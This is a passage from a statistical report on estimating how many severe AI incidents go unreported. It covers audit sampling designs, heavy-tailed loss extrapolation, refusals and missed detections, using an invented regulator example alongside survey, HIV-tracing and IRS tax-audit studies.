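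*Layered Hill Estimator for Extreme Data in Clusters* (Kang and Owada, 2024) presents a way to estimate the tail when the most extreme observations are incomplete. It treats observations as points in space. The most extreme points are usually isolated, while pairs of neighbouring points appear only closer to the centre, and groups of three closer still. An estimator that uses only pairs or larger groups therefore relies on these inner layers and is less sensitive to gaps in the outermost one. To demonstrate the problem, Kang and Owada generated 10,000 points with an exponent of 2.5. The ordinary Hill method gave 2.5 with all the data and 3.6 when the 100 most extreme points were missing. Their theory requires a density that is the same in every direction, though they expect to be able to relax this. For dollar losses, two incidents would be neighbours if their costs differed by less than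 a set amount.

Both methods assume that incidents are missing only at the very top of the severity range. This would hold if deployers settled every incident above $20 million in secret and reported all the others. If the chance of a report instead falls gradually with severity, incidents are missing at every level. Under the reporting model in the invented example, the reported severities follow an exact Pareto distribution with an index of 1.7, so their Hill plot looks like that of a complete dataset. When Zou and colleagues tested their method on complete Pareto samples, it correctly estimated that almost nothing was missing. It would give the same estimate here, even though 50 of the 60 severe incidents are missing.

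Their check would not reveal the mistake either. If the analyst removed the largest reports herself, the method would detect roughly the number she had removed, and the index would stay near 1.7. The layered estimator would do no better, because the inner layers are missing incidents in the same way and also give an index of 1.7. Only information from outside the reports can show that the true index is 1.2.

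### Losses larger than any yet seen

Audits supply that information for the severities that auditors encounter. A regulator may also want to plan for losses larger than any on record. Weighting cannot help with these directly because there are no recorded cases to weight.

Deuber and colleagues distinguish quantiles by how many observations an analyst should expect beyond them. If the number is large and grows with the sample, the weighted quantile works. If it is below one, the direct estimate is strongly biased, because it can never exceed the largest observation. They therefore extrapolate from a less extreme point. In the notation used here, the severity that a share *p* of severe incidents reaches is

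*t × (1 / p)^(1/α)*

They illustrated this with samples of 1,000 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. Extrapolating from the top 10% gave approximately unbiased estimates of quantiles that most samples did not reach. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two steps to groups that share recorded characteristics, such as deployments in one sector. Under its model every group has the same tail index, so an analyst could estimate the index from all the sectors together.

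Extrapolation greatly magnifies any error in the index. If 1/α is off by 0.1, the estimate of the loss that one severe incident in 1,000 exceeds is off by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or about two. In the invented example, the correct figure for that loss is $316 million. Using the table above, an analyst whose one audited case cost $1.2 million would estimate less than $6 million, and one whose case cost $10 million would estimate about $1 trillion. For this reason, Deuber and colleagues' theory limits how far an analyst can extrapolate from a given number of tail cases.

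More audits would reduce this error but not eliminate it. Even if the regulator audited every deployment and learned all 60 severities, the standard error of 1/α would still be 0.83 / √60, or about 0.11, because a different year would have produced different incidents. A 95% confidence interval for the one-in-1,000 loss would then run from about $75 million to $1.4 billion.

Even that interval assumes that the same Pareto pattern continues beyond the largest observed loss. Alfons and colleagues describe a weighted plot on which Pareto data form a straight line, so an analyst can check the pattern within the range of her data but not beyond it. If losses of $1 million to $20 million come from separate failures at individual firms, they may be of little use for estimating the losses from a fault in a widely used model that affects thousands of deployments on the same day.

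## How many audits are needed and where to spend them

More audits would make all of these estimates less variable, and a regulator with a fixed budget can also choose which deployments to audit. The effects of how many audits are done and where are easiest to calculate for the count of severe incidents. Estimating the tail index or total harm requires at least as many audits as estimating that count.

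### The error of a uniform draw

Suppose that *M* non-reporters had severe incidents and that auditors select each non-reporter independently with probability η. As before, a severe case adds 1/η to the estimate if auditors select it and nothing otherwise, which averages 1. The variance of its contribution is therefore

*η × (1/η)² − 1² = (1 − η) / η*

Because the selections are independent, the variances add up:

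*variance of the estimated count = M × (1 − η) / η*

The reported severe cases add no variance because the regulator already knows about them. Drawing a fixed number of deployments, as in the invented example, gives almost the same result when severe cases are this rare.

In the example, *M* is 50 and η is 1/49, so the variance is 50 × 48, or 2,400. Its square root is the standard error of 49 given earlier. The chance of finding no severe case is (1 − η)^*M*.

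For a target standard error *s*, the regulator needs η = *M* / (*M* + *s*²). A standard error of 15 requires η = 50/275, or about 17,800 audits. Even then, a 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 30 to 90.

| Audits (invented example) | Severe cases found, on average | Standard error | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 49 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 2.6 | 30 | 7% |
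| 10,000 | 5.1 | 21 | 0.5% |
| 17,800 | 9.1 | 15 | below 0.01% |
| 32,700 | 16.7 | 10 | below 0.01% |

The precision of a uniform draw depends mostly on how many severe cases it finds. The standard error relative to *M* is the square root of (1 − η) / (*M*η), where *M*η is the expected number found. Population size therefore matters much less than how rare severe harm is. With ten times as many non-reporters and ten times as many severe cases, the same relative precision would take about 21,300 audits instead of 17,800.

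The regulator has to guess *M* when it plans the audits. After the audits, the analyst estimates the variance by adding (1 − η)/η² for each severe case found. With one such case, the estimated standard error is about 48, close to the correct figure. If auditors find none, the estimated variance is zero, and the analyst would report ten severe incidents with no margin of error.

### What a clean audit can rule out

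The rule of three gives a better answer when random checks find nothing. If a share *p* of units had severe incidents, the chance that *n* checks would all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or approximately *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A clean result therefore gives a 95% upper bound of

*p ≤ 3 / n*

For other confidence levels, the 3 becomes −log(1 − confidence), which is 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this kind of adjustable formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect.

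If 2,000 audits in the invented example find no severe cases, the upper bound is 3/2,000 of the 98,000 non-reporters, or 147 severe cases. Including the ten reported cases, the regulator could say only that the total was between 10 and 157.

Drug regulators have a similar problem when patients report a side effect that never appeared in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that official guidance advises companies to calculate the side effect's frequency with the rule of three, and not to use the rate of voluntary reports. The rule gives an upper bound, which can overstate how common the side effect is.

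The rule also assumes that each check would have found the harm if it was there. *Missing data as data* includes the same caveat in its example of a city where residents report no burglaries. The evidence that burglary is rare gets stronger as more residents answer, but only if they answer truthfully.

For very large frames, the upper bound on missed incidents stays high even after many clean checks. Anthropic's search for incidents left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If reviewers checked a random 10,000 of these and found nothing, up to about 140,000 could still contain missed incidents. Lowering that bound to 100 would take about 14 million clean checks, or about one and a half times the number of flagged transcripts that Claude reviewed. An AI reviewer could probably do this, but any incidents it overlooked would make the bound too low.

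Human experts can check far fewer cases. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for questions about Parkinson's disease, researchers drew 100 random conversations that their triage had passed as adequate. Two neurologists read 50 each, looking for safety problems the triage had missed. The researchers based the sample size on how many conversations the neurologists had time to review. Even if the neurologists had found no problems in the 100 conversations, the true rate of missed problems could have been 3%.

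### Dividing audits between flagged and unflagged deployments

Suppose a screen in the invented example flags 4,900 of the 98,000 non-reporters, including 40 of the 50 with severe incidents, which gives it a recall of 80%. About one in 120 flagged deployments had a severe incident, compared with one in 9,310 among the 93,100 unflagged deployments.

Let group *g* contain *N_g* non-reporters and *M_g* severe cases, and let it receive *n_g* audits. Since η in that group is *n_g* / *N_g*, the variance of the total is

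*Σ M_g × N_g / n_g − M*

One more audit in a group reduces the variance by about *M_g* × *N_g* / *n_g*². If this reduction were larger in one group than in the other, the regulator could improve the estimate by moving an audit there. At the best split the two reductions are equal, which means that

*n_g is proportional to √(M_g × N_g)*

This is a special case of Neyman allocation, which assigns audits in proportion to a group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, that standard deviation is about √(*M_g* / *N_g*), which gives the formula above.

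In the example, the square roots are 443 for the flagged group and 965 for the unflagged group, so Neyman allocation assigns about 630 of the 2,000 audits to flagged deployments and 1,370 to unflagged ones. This lowers the standard error from 49 to 31. Reaching 31 without a screen would take nearly 5,000 audits. To reach a standard error of 15, the regulator would need about 7,200 audits instead of 17,800. With a better screen that flagged 49 of the 50 severe cases, the best split of 2,000 audits would give a standard error of 16.

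Spending two-thirds of the budget on unflagged deployments makes sense even though severe incidents are 76 times less common there, because auditing too few of them makes the estimate less precise. If the regulator instead audited 1,400 flagged deployments and only 600 unflagged ones, each severe case found in the unflagged group would count as 155, and the standard error would rise to just over 40. In 94% of draws, auditors would find none of the ten severe cases that the screen missed. The estimate would then average 50, with a calculated standard error of about 10, so the analyst would usually report too low a number with too much confidence. In the other 6% of draws, the missed cases that auditors found would add at least 155 to the estimate.

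| Audits of flagged / unflagged deployments (invented example) | Standard error if the screen flags 40 of 50 | Standard error if it flags 49 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 1,900 (same chance for all) | 49 | 49 |
| 630 / 1,370 | 31 | 20 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 33 | 17 |
| 1,230 / 770 | 36 | 16 |
| 1,400 / 600 | 41 | 17 |
| 1,600 / 400 | 49 | 18 |
| 1,900 / 100 | 97 | 32 |

When the screen flags 40 of the 50 cases, splitting the audits 1,600 to 400 between flagged and unflagged deployments makes each deployment's chance of an audit proportional to its risk. This split gives exactly the same error as ignoring the screen. Under Neyman allocation, the chance rises only with the square root of the risk, so a deployment 76 times as risky as another is about nine times as likely to be audited.

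The number of severe cases found is also a poor guide to precision when the weights differ. Auditing 1,900 flagged deployments and 100 unflagged ones would find about 15 severe cases instead of one, but it would double the standard error. An even split is close to the best choice in both columns, so it is a reasonable default for a regulator that does not know how good its screen is.

The best number of audits in a group also depends on the cost per audit, and falls with the square root of that cost. Flagged deployments might take longer to audit because there is more to investigate. If they cost four times as much to audit as unflagged ones, the ratio of flagged to unflagged audits should be half as large as it would be if the costs were equal.

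The screen may be expensive to run. The textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* covers designs in which the first phase is also a sample. Its example is a European land survey that classifies points on a grid, partly from aerial and satellite images, and then uses the classes to choose a smaller random sample. Each phase adds to the variance. In the invented example, the regulator could screen a random half of the non-reporters and use all 2,000 audits on that half. Each deployment's overall chance of an audit would be the same as before, so the standard error would still be 31.

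### When nobody knows the screen's recall

Neyman allocation requires knowing the number of severe cases in each group, which is what the audits are meant to find. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call it generally infeasible for monitoring AI classifiers. A pilot study would not help much. If auditors first checked 250 deployments in each group, they would find about two severe cases among the flagged deployments but have less than a 3% chance of finding any among the unflagged ones.

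Recall is hard to measure even for far more common conditions. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* considers software that identifies patients with a disease from their medical records. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random 500 will include about ten of them. If the software finds nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 60% to nearly 100%. The paper proposes checking a larger share of flagged patients, which brings more true cases into the sample.

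That remedy is less useful when almost all the uncertainty lies in the unflagged group. Suppose auditors in the invented example split their 2,000 audits evenly. Nine times in ten they would find no severe case among the unflagged deployments and would estimate the screen's recall at 100%. By the rule of three, the screen could still have missed about 280 cases, which would put recall as low as 13%. To rule out ten missed cases with 95% confidence, they would need to audit about 24,000 unflagged deployments and find no severe case.

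A regulator might therefore want to spend the whole budget on the flagged group. If the screen's recall is 80%, the estimate would average 50 instead of 60, with a standard error of 8. Its typical error, including the bias, would be about 13, compared with 31 for the best unbiased design. So if the regulator had good reason to trust its screen, the biased method would give the more accurate number.

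But the regulator could not tell from those audits whether the trust was justified. If the screen had flagged only 10 of the 50 severe cases, the same method would give an average estimate of 20, with an even smaller standard error. Random audits of unflagged deployments provide only a little protection against this at this scale. With 1,000 of them, auditors would still have a 65% chance of finding none of the 40 missed cases.

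### How statistical agencies allocate follow-up

Statistical agencies face a milder version of the same choice when they decide which non-respondents to pursue. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, compared options for the US Census Bureau's 2017 Economic Census. A few large businesses often account for most of an industry's total, so they assumed that the agency would pursue all of the largest non-respondents and sample only the smaller ones.

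The simplest option follows up the same fraction of non-respondents in every industry. This keeps the weights equal and should give the lowest sampling variance of the options considered, but it may leave too few responses in industries where many firms did not answer. Two alternatives follow up a larger fraction in those industries. One makes response rates as equal as possible across industries. The other meets a target response rate in each industry while keeping the sampling fractions as similar as possible, because unequal fractions raise the variance. Thompson and colleagues warn that the extra variance from following up only a sample can completely cancel out the reduction in bias.

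Always auditing the largest units, as suggested earlier for AI firms, would improve some estimates more than others. Suppose the 500 largest non-reporting deployments in the invented example account for 20 of the 50 unreported severe incidents. If auditors check all 500 and use the other 1,500 audits for a random draw from the rest, the standard error of the count falls only from 49 to 44. The estimate of total harm could improve much more, because a catastrophe at one of the largest deployments would have a weight of 1 instead of 49 or more.

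Response-rate targets are harder to apply to AI incident reports. A business that ignores the Economic Census has figures it failed to provide, but most AI deployers that file no incident report have nothing to report. A sector may have few reports because deployers hide incidents or because few incidents occur, so a low reporting rate alone is not a good reason to audit it more heavily.

Agencies also follow up much larger shares than the 2% in the invented example. In the Canadian trial that Mather and colleagues describe, a random 75% of non-respondents received telephone follow-up in the fall of 2022, and 50% did in early 2024. The others received only letters, emails and text messages. In simulations, reducing the share to 25% lowered the effective sample size but did not substantially increase the bias, as long as the estimator accounted for the subsampling.

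### AI classifiers as the first phase

An AI classifier can serve as the screen, and recent research measures how much human checking this saves. One approach, prediction-powered inference, combines a small human-labelled sample with a much larger set of machine predictions (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). If the labelled sample is drawn uniformly at random, the calculation is the same as the correction with *m(X)* described earlier.

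The gain depends on how often the classifier is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance. Let θ be the true share of harmful units, *r* the classifier's recall, *f* the share of harmless units that it flags, and *q* the share of all units that it flags. If there are *m* human labels and a practically unlimited number of predictions, the variance is

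*{(1 − θ) × f + θ × (1 − r) − (θ − q)²} / m*

Without the classifier, the variance is θ × (1 − θ) / *m*. When harm and flags are both rare, the squared terms are negligible, and the classifier helps only if (1 − θ) × *f* is smaller than θ × *r*, which means that more than half of the flagged units must really be harmful.

The screen in the invented example falls far short of this standard, because only 40 of the 4,900 deployments it flags are severe cases. Treating every flag as a predicted severe incident would make the variance of the estimate more than 90 times what it would be with the audits alone. Predicting a one-in-120 chance for each flagged deployment would avoid that problem, but it would barely improve the estimate from a uniform draw, as with the predictions discussed earlier. The screen is more useful for choosing which deployments to audit.

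In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) collect more human labels where the model is uncertain. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show that the best selection probability for each unit is proportional to the typical size of the model's error. When the model predicts a near-zero chance of harm for every unit, this reduces to the square-root rule above.

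The method can be less precise than a uniform draw if the model is confident and wrong, because its worst errors then have a small chance of selection and a huge weight. Li and colleagues found this with survey data on a US presidential candidate's approval when they trained the model on too little data. Language models' stated confidence caused a similar problem in labelling text. Their remedy is to choose a sampling rule between the one based on the model's error estimates and a uniform draw, depending on how reliable those estimates are. In their tests, this was essentially never worse than either. In the invented example, going halfway from the 1,900-to-100 split to a uniform draw gives the even split and reduces the standard error from 97 to 33.

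*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smooth sampling rule from the data. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum chance of selection for every item and updates the sampling rule as labels arrive. Its confidence intervals also remain valid if the analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are precise enough, which ordinary intervals generally do not. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of AI models, this method needed about 870 human labels, 21% fewer than the 1,100 required by the best competing method.

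We can infer little about severe incidents from that saving, because the target was an interval ten percentage points wide. That width is useful for estimating human preferences, but for the 98,000 non-reporters in the invented example, it would span 9,800 deployments.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested a rarer outcome, a classifier that was wrong in 0.44% of about 342,000 cases. They compared each design's mean squared error with that of random sampling, using 500 labels:

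- Dividing the cases into groups and sampling each in proportion to its size was 2.6 times as efficient.
- Favouring cases with high risk scores was 4.2 times as efficient.
- Combining the two was 6.3 times as efficient, although with 2,500 labels the combination did slightly worse than risk scores alone.

These gains are large, but the errors were almost nine times as common as unreported severe incidents in the invented example, and probably easier to predict. Proportional sampling of groups can be 2.6 times as efficient only if a typical error falls in a group where the classifier is wrong more than half the time. No group in the invented example comes close to that rate, so proportional sampling gains nothing there. On another dataset, of breast cancer cases, favouring high scores was slightly worse than random sampling.

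*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined rarer failures, with a budget of 1,024 labelled outputs for each estimate of how often a language model failed. Direct sampling found no failures in most of the tests. Where the samples covered failures poorly, estimates that relied on reweighting fell far below the true count, or far above it when one rare failure appeared and dominated the result.

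The closest working example of the whole design is at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Each day, the system draws a random sample of posts, giving widely seen and high-risk posts a greater chance of selection. Posts without a risk score can still be selected. A language model labels the sample, and staff check a random subset of its labels. To calculate the estimate, the system weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection.

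Using risk scores made violations 6 to 11.4 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues measured precision in a simulation where 0.5% of 300,000 items broke the rules. With 10,000 labels, moderate use of the scores made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Without the scores, an interval that narrow would require more than three times as many labels. Relying on the scores too heavily made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate use. Less accurate scores widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate practically unbiased.

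Pinterest can produce 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy because a language model needs only the post and the written rules, but establishing what harm an AI deployment caused usually takes an investigation. If a regulator used AI labels in place of audits, false positives could also outnumber the real cases. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. The same rate in the invented example would add 98 false severe incidents to the 50 real ones.

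An analyst who knows the labeller's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* can correct the measured share:

*true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)*

But she would need to know *f* very precisely, because an error of 0.01 percentage points would change the count by about ten cases, a fifth of the true number.

Pinterest also averages its estimates over seven days, which divides the standard error by about √7 if the daily errors are independent. A regulator could likewise average its estimates over several years. With 2,000 audits a year and the screen that flags 40 of 50 severe cases, the average annual count would have a standard error of about 15 after four years. But the AI systems, their users and the screen's recall would probably all change over that time, so the average could be a poor guide to the current year.

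## When audits are refused, miss the harm or dispute it

Every calculation so far assumes that auditors resolve each case they draw, notice any severe harm and grade it correctly. Errors on these points do not average out as the sample grows, so a regulator could triple its audits and still have the same bias in its estimate.

### Audits that nobody can finish

Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 audits in the invented example remain unresolved because firms refuse access, close down or have deleted their logs. The auditors selected deployments at random, but firms now influence which severities the auditors learn. A severe incident gives a firm a reason to refuse, so severities may again be missing not at random, this time among the deployments selected for audit.

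An analyst could drop the unresolved cases and count each of the other 1,500 audits as 65 deployments instead of 49. This assumes that severe harm is equally common in resolved and unresolved cases. If auditors fail to resolve a quarter of all cases but 60% of the severe ones, the estimate will average 37 instead of 60.

Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, avoid any such assumption. They fill in the lowest possible value for every unresolved case to get a lower bound, then the highest possible value to get an upper bound. Let *N* be the number of non-reporters, *u* the share of audits that remain unresolved, and *a* the share of resolved audits that found severe harm. For a count of severe incidents, the bounds are

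*lower bound = reported cases + N × (1 − u) × a*

*upper bound = lower bound + N × u*

If auditors find one severe incident in their 1,500 resolved audits, the lower bound is 59 and the upper bound is 24,559. Sampling error widens the range further.

Coppock and colleagues developed the method for experiments and tested it in one about news coverage. Their 1,980 participants read an article that described American voters as either polarised or moderate. Ten days later, the researchers asked them how far apart typical Democrats and Republicans were, on a scale from 0 to 6. They offered $1 for this second survey, and 536 people did not respond. The researchers then offered $4 to 100 of these people, chosen at random, and 72 completed the survey. Without the follow-up, the effect of reading the "polarised" article could have been anywhere from −1.54 to 1.71. With it, the range was much narrower,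 from −0.34 to 0.57, but still included zero.

The method works much worse for rare outcomes. When a quarter of audits are unresolved, the range for non-reporters is 25 percentage points wide, however common the harm is. If 40% of resolved audits found harm, the true rate would be between 30% and 55%, which a regulator could use. But in the invented example, the range for severe harm is 0.05% to about 25%. Each unresolved audit adds 49 cases to the upper bound, as many as a confirmed severe incident adds to the estimate.

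More audits would not narrow the gap between the bounds. When Coppock and colleagues made a simulated sample 100 times larger, the confidence interval shrank but the gap stayed the same. In the invented example, the gap would still be 24,500 with 20,000 audits if a quarter of them were unresolved.

### How many follow-ups succeed

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, followed up a random half of its non-respondents in 2004. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, reports that interviewers had completed 2,162 interviews after about ten weeks. Another 2,171 people had not responded but might still agree to an interview. The survey kept 1,086 of them at random and dropped the rest. Interviewers spent about ten more weeks pursuing these people and 143 others who had made appointments or given partial interviews. They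 completed 650 more interviews, 53% of the cases they pursued. The overall response rate was 70.4%, with the random half weighted to represent all the non-respondents.

Smith also describes two surveys, on health and on family growth, that obtained responses from 40% of their follow-up samples. The US Census Bureau did much better in two trial surveys in 2000 and 2001. Mail and telephone responses covered 60% of the sample. The Bureau then made home visits to a random part of the remainder, and the responses represented another 36% of the sample, which implies that about 90% of the visits succeeded.

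HIV researchers have similar difficulties. In the Zambian study by Holmes and colleagues, described earlier, tracers did not resolve a quarter of cases. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* (Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for 680 young patients in Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe by text message, phone call and home visit. Tracers found out whether 462 of them were alive, but did not resolve the other 32% of cases.

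The next table applies these completion rates to the invented example.

| Follow-up | Share resolved | Severe cases added to the upper bound (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and family growth surveys | 40% | 58,800 |
| General Social Survey | 53% | 46,200 |
| Young HIV patients | 68% | 31,400 |
| News experiment | 72% | 27,400 |
| Census Bureau trial surveys | 90% | 9,800 |

Even at the Census Bureau's rate, the bounds would tell a regulator almost nothing about severe harm.

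### Replacing refusals or modelling them

Auditors who meet a refusal could draw another deployment at random and still complete 2,000 audits, but the replacements would also come from firms that cooperate, so the bias would be the same as from reweighting. Replacement is defensible when an audit fails for a reason unrelated to harm, such as an inspector falling ill. If a firm deletes all its logs after 30 days, the loss may also be unrelated to severity, but a firm that deletes them after an incident is effectively refusing the audit.

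An analyst can instead model the chance that an audit succeeds. Nyakato and colleagues fitted separate models of which lost patients the study selected for tracing and which of those the tracers found. The patients who were found were younger at their last visit than those who were not (a median of 17.6 years against 21.1) and more often had weakened immune systems (29% against 19%). Weights based on such characteristics can correct for these differences, but not for a death that itself made a family harder to trace.

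Levis and colleagues point out that reviewing existing records avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to agree to an interview. Modelling refusals is therefore easiest to defend when auditors know a lot about each deployment and the firm has little control over whether they finish the audit.

A better option is to sample again, this time from the unresolved cases. Suppose auditors draw 100 of the 500 at random, pursue them by every available means and resolve them all. If they find no severe harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 500 involved any. The unresolved cases could then add up to about 640 to the estimate, instead of 24,500. That is still more than ten times the true total, but the reduction takes only 100 intensive investigations.

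### When auditors look and do not see

Auditors may also complete an audit and miss the harm. Let *s* be the chance that they detect a severe incident in a deployment they audit. In the invented example, if they resolve every case, the estimate averages

*10 + 50 × s*

If *s* is 0.5, the average estimate is 35, and auditing all 98,000 non-reporters would not change it. The standard error from 2,000 audits would fall from 49 to 35, so the estimate would look more precise because auditors had missed half the cases. Finding no severe cases would also be weaker evidence. If 2,000 audits find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 147 unreported severe cases with perfect detection and 294 if *s* is 0.5.

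Whether an audit detects a harm depends on its method. Nyakato and colleagues also linked lost patients in South Africa's Western Cape to electronic health records. Of the 1,310 they linked, 3.4% had died, compared with 13.4% of those whom tracers found in the other countries. Differences between the patients may explain some of the gap, but the records were also unlikely to include deaths outside health facilities, which home visits could uncover.

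If audits are less likely to detect harm the more severe it is, they will make the severe tail look too light, just as selective reporting does. The best evidence that this can happen comes from tax audits.

### What random tax audits missed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people fail to report. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. By design, the sample included many high earners, with 12,003 in the top 1%, and the researchers weighted it to represent all taxpayers. The paper uses "evasion" for any failure to comply, intentional or not.

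Auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of true income. The unreported share was 4% to 5% across most of the income distribution, but only 0.6% among the top 0.01% of earners. The lower figure could mean that the richest taxpayers were unusually honest or that the auditors missed their evasion.

Guyton and colleagues checked this against IRS audits targeted at suspicious taxpayers. These covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and the auditors recommended $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed. The random audits implied less than 0.05%. The difference may not be statistically significant, because few taxpayers in the random sample were that rich. But the random-audit estimate is precise enough to rule out the evasion rate implied by assuming that targeted audits found half of the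 group's evasion, which is still a cautious assumption.

The researchers then looked at people who had disclosed offshore accounts during a crackdown that began in 2008. In random audits, auditors had previously examined 187 people who first declared such accounts between 2009 and 2011, and had flagged fewer than five for failing to declare them. But most of those audits took place before auditors specifically checked for offshore accounts. A fairer test comes from 98 people whose offshore reporting the auditors had checked and who later joined a voluntary disclosure programme. The auditors had flagged fewer than five of these people too, which suggests that *s* was about 4% or less.

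That figure may be too low, because anyone caught by a random audit would have had nothing left to disclose later. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the full random sample. Auditors there detected undeclared accounts far less often than people later disclosed them. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% eventually appeared on the disclosure lists.

Auditors who examined a private business owner's personal tax return also rarely examined the business's own return. When the IRS separately audited 4,515 randomly chosen S corporations, a type of private firm whose owners pay the tax on its profits, it found they had not reported 19.5% of their net income.

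Guyton and colleagues estimated the missing evasion under three sets of assumptions:

| Estimate | Share of unreported income that belongs to the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 11.4% |
| Low assumptions | 20.7% |
| Main assumptions | 33.0% |
| High assumptions | 44.2% |

Total unreported income rose by only 11% to 29%, so the audits had estimated the total tolerably well but the amount at the top very poorly. Random audits of AI deployments could fail in the same way if severe incidents are also the best hidden.

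### Objections to the tax estimates

The increase at the top partly follows from the assumptions, because all three sets assign much of the missing evasion to rich taxpayers. Later bank data support the main set, at least for offshore wealth. They indicate that the top 0.01% owned about 33% of wealth in tax havens, compared with 36% under the main assumptions and 23% under the low ones. However, the data come from 2015 to 2018, after the crackdown had changed people's behaviour.

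The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticised an earlier version of the study. According to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021), the two accepted that random audits miss evasion at the top of the income distribution but argued that the study overestimated how much. Much of the dispute concerned an IRS correction called detection-controlled estimation. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much unreported income as average ones, so the IRS estimates how much they would find if they handled every audit.

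The earlier study multiplied all detected evasion of a given type by the same factor. Auten and Splinter pointed out that taxpayers with large detected evasion had probably met a thorough auditor, and so needed a smaller correction. Reck and colleagues replied that the same factor is also too small for taxpayers whose auditors missed most of their evasion. Suppose one auditor in ten finds all evasion and the others find 20%. Together they find 28%, so the average correction is a factor of 3.6. This is too high for taxpayers with a thorough auditor, who need no correction, and too low for the rest, who need a factor of 5.

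When Reck and colleagues applied Auten and Splinter's factors to the IRS data, their estimate of evasion by the top 1% fell. They acknowledged that their own method might overestimate evasion at the very top, but considered the alternative factors arbitrary. The 2025 version instead distributes the correction in several ways, which give the top 1% between 21.9% and 39.4% of unreported income. Auten and Splinter's figure is about 18%. The evidence that auditors missed evasion at the top is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size, because those estimates depend on assumptions that no one has been able to test fully.

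### Measuring the chance of detection

A regulator that knew *s* could correct the count by dividing the weight of each severe case by *s*. If *s* were 0.5, each case would count as 98 instead of 49.

A regulator can estimate *s* by having two teams audit the same deployments independently. The share of the second team's cases that the first team also found estimates the first team's *s*. This is capture-recapture again, with two audit teams in place of two databases. In the invented example, 2,000 audits cover only about one severe incident, so the regulator would have to rely on the 41 or so mild ones. If each team found 31 of these, with 23 on both teams' lists, the estimate of *s* would be 23/31, or 74%.

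Repeat audits cannot reveal harm that neither team can detect. Suppose 20 of the 41 incidents left no trace in the records, and each team found 19 of the other 21, with 17 in common. The estimate of *s* would be 17/19, or 89%, although each team had found only 46% of the 41 incidents. Detection-controlled estimation has the same weakness, because it assumes that the best auditors find everything. Guyton and colleagues argue that this assumption is too strong for offshore accounts, which hardly any auditor detected.

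Planted test cases avoid this problem because the regulator knows the right answer in advance. Without telling the auditors, it could insert fabricated transcripts of harmful sessions among real ones, or send them to deployments where a court had already established severe harm. If auditors detected 45 of 50 such cases, the estimate of *s* would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%.

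The result applies only to harm that resembles the test cases. Fabricated transcripts contain only the kinds of harm their designers thought of, and an incident that reached court has usually left more evidence than one a firm concealed. Deployments with reported incidents would also be unrepresentative, because a firm that files a report has less reason to hide the evidence. These tests are therefore likely to overestimate *s* for concealed incidents.

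### Disagreement about harm, cause and severity

Auditors and firms can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a severe AI incident. A firm may deny that any harm occurred, as hospital staff did for many events that inspectors classed as harm. It may blame a human operator instead of the AI, or value a loss at $800,000 when the auditors value it at $1.2 million.

Misgrading matters because mild incidents are much more common than severe ones. In the invented example, the non-reporters include 2,010 mild incidents and 50 severe ones. Suppose auditors grade 5% of mild incidents as severe and 5% of severe incidents as mild. They will find about 41 mild incidents and grade two of them as severe. Each of those two has a weight of 49, so together they add about 100 to the estimate of severe cases. Grading severe incidents as mild removes only two or three. The estimate will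 average 158 instead of 60, and about two-thirds of the incidents that auditors grade as severe will be mild.

Even balanced errors in valuing losses raise the count. Suppose auditors are equally likely to double a loss or halve it, and that the Pareto tail with an α of 1.2 extends down to $500,000. The number of incidents that appear to reach $1 million is then multiplied by

*(2^1.2 + 2^−1.2) / 2 = 1.37*

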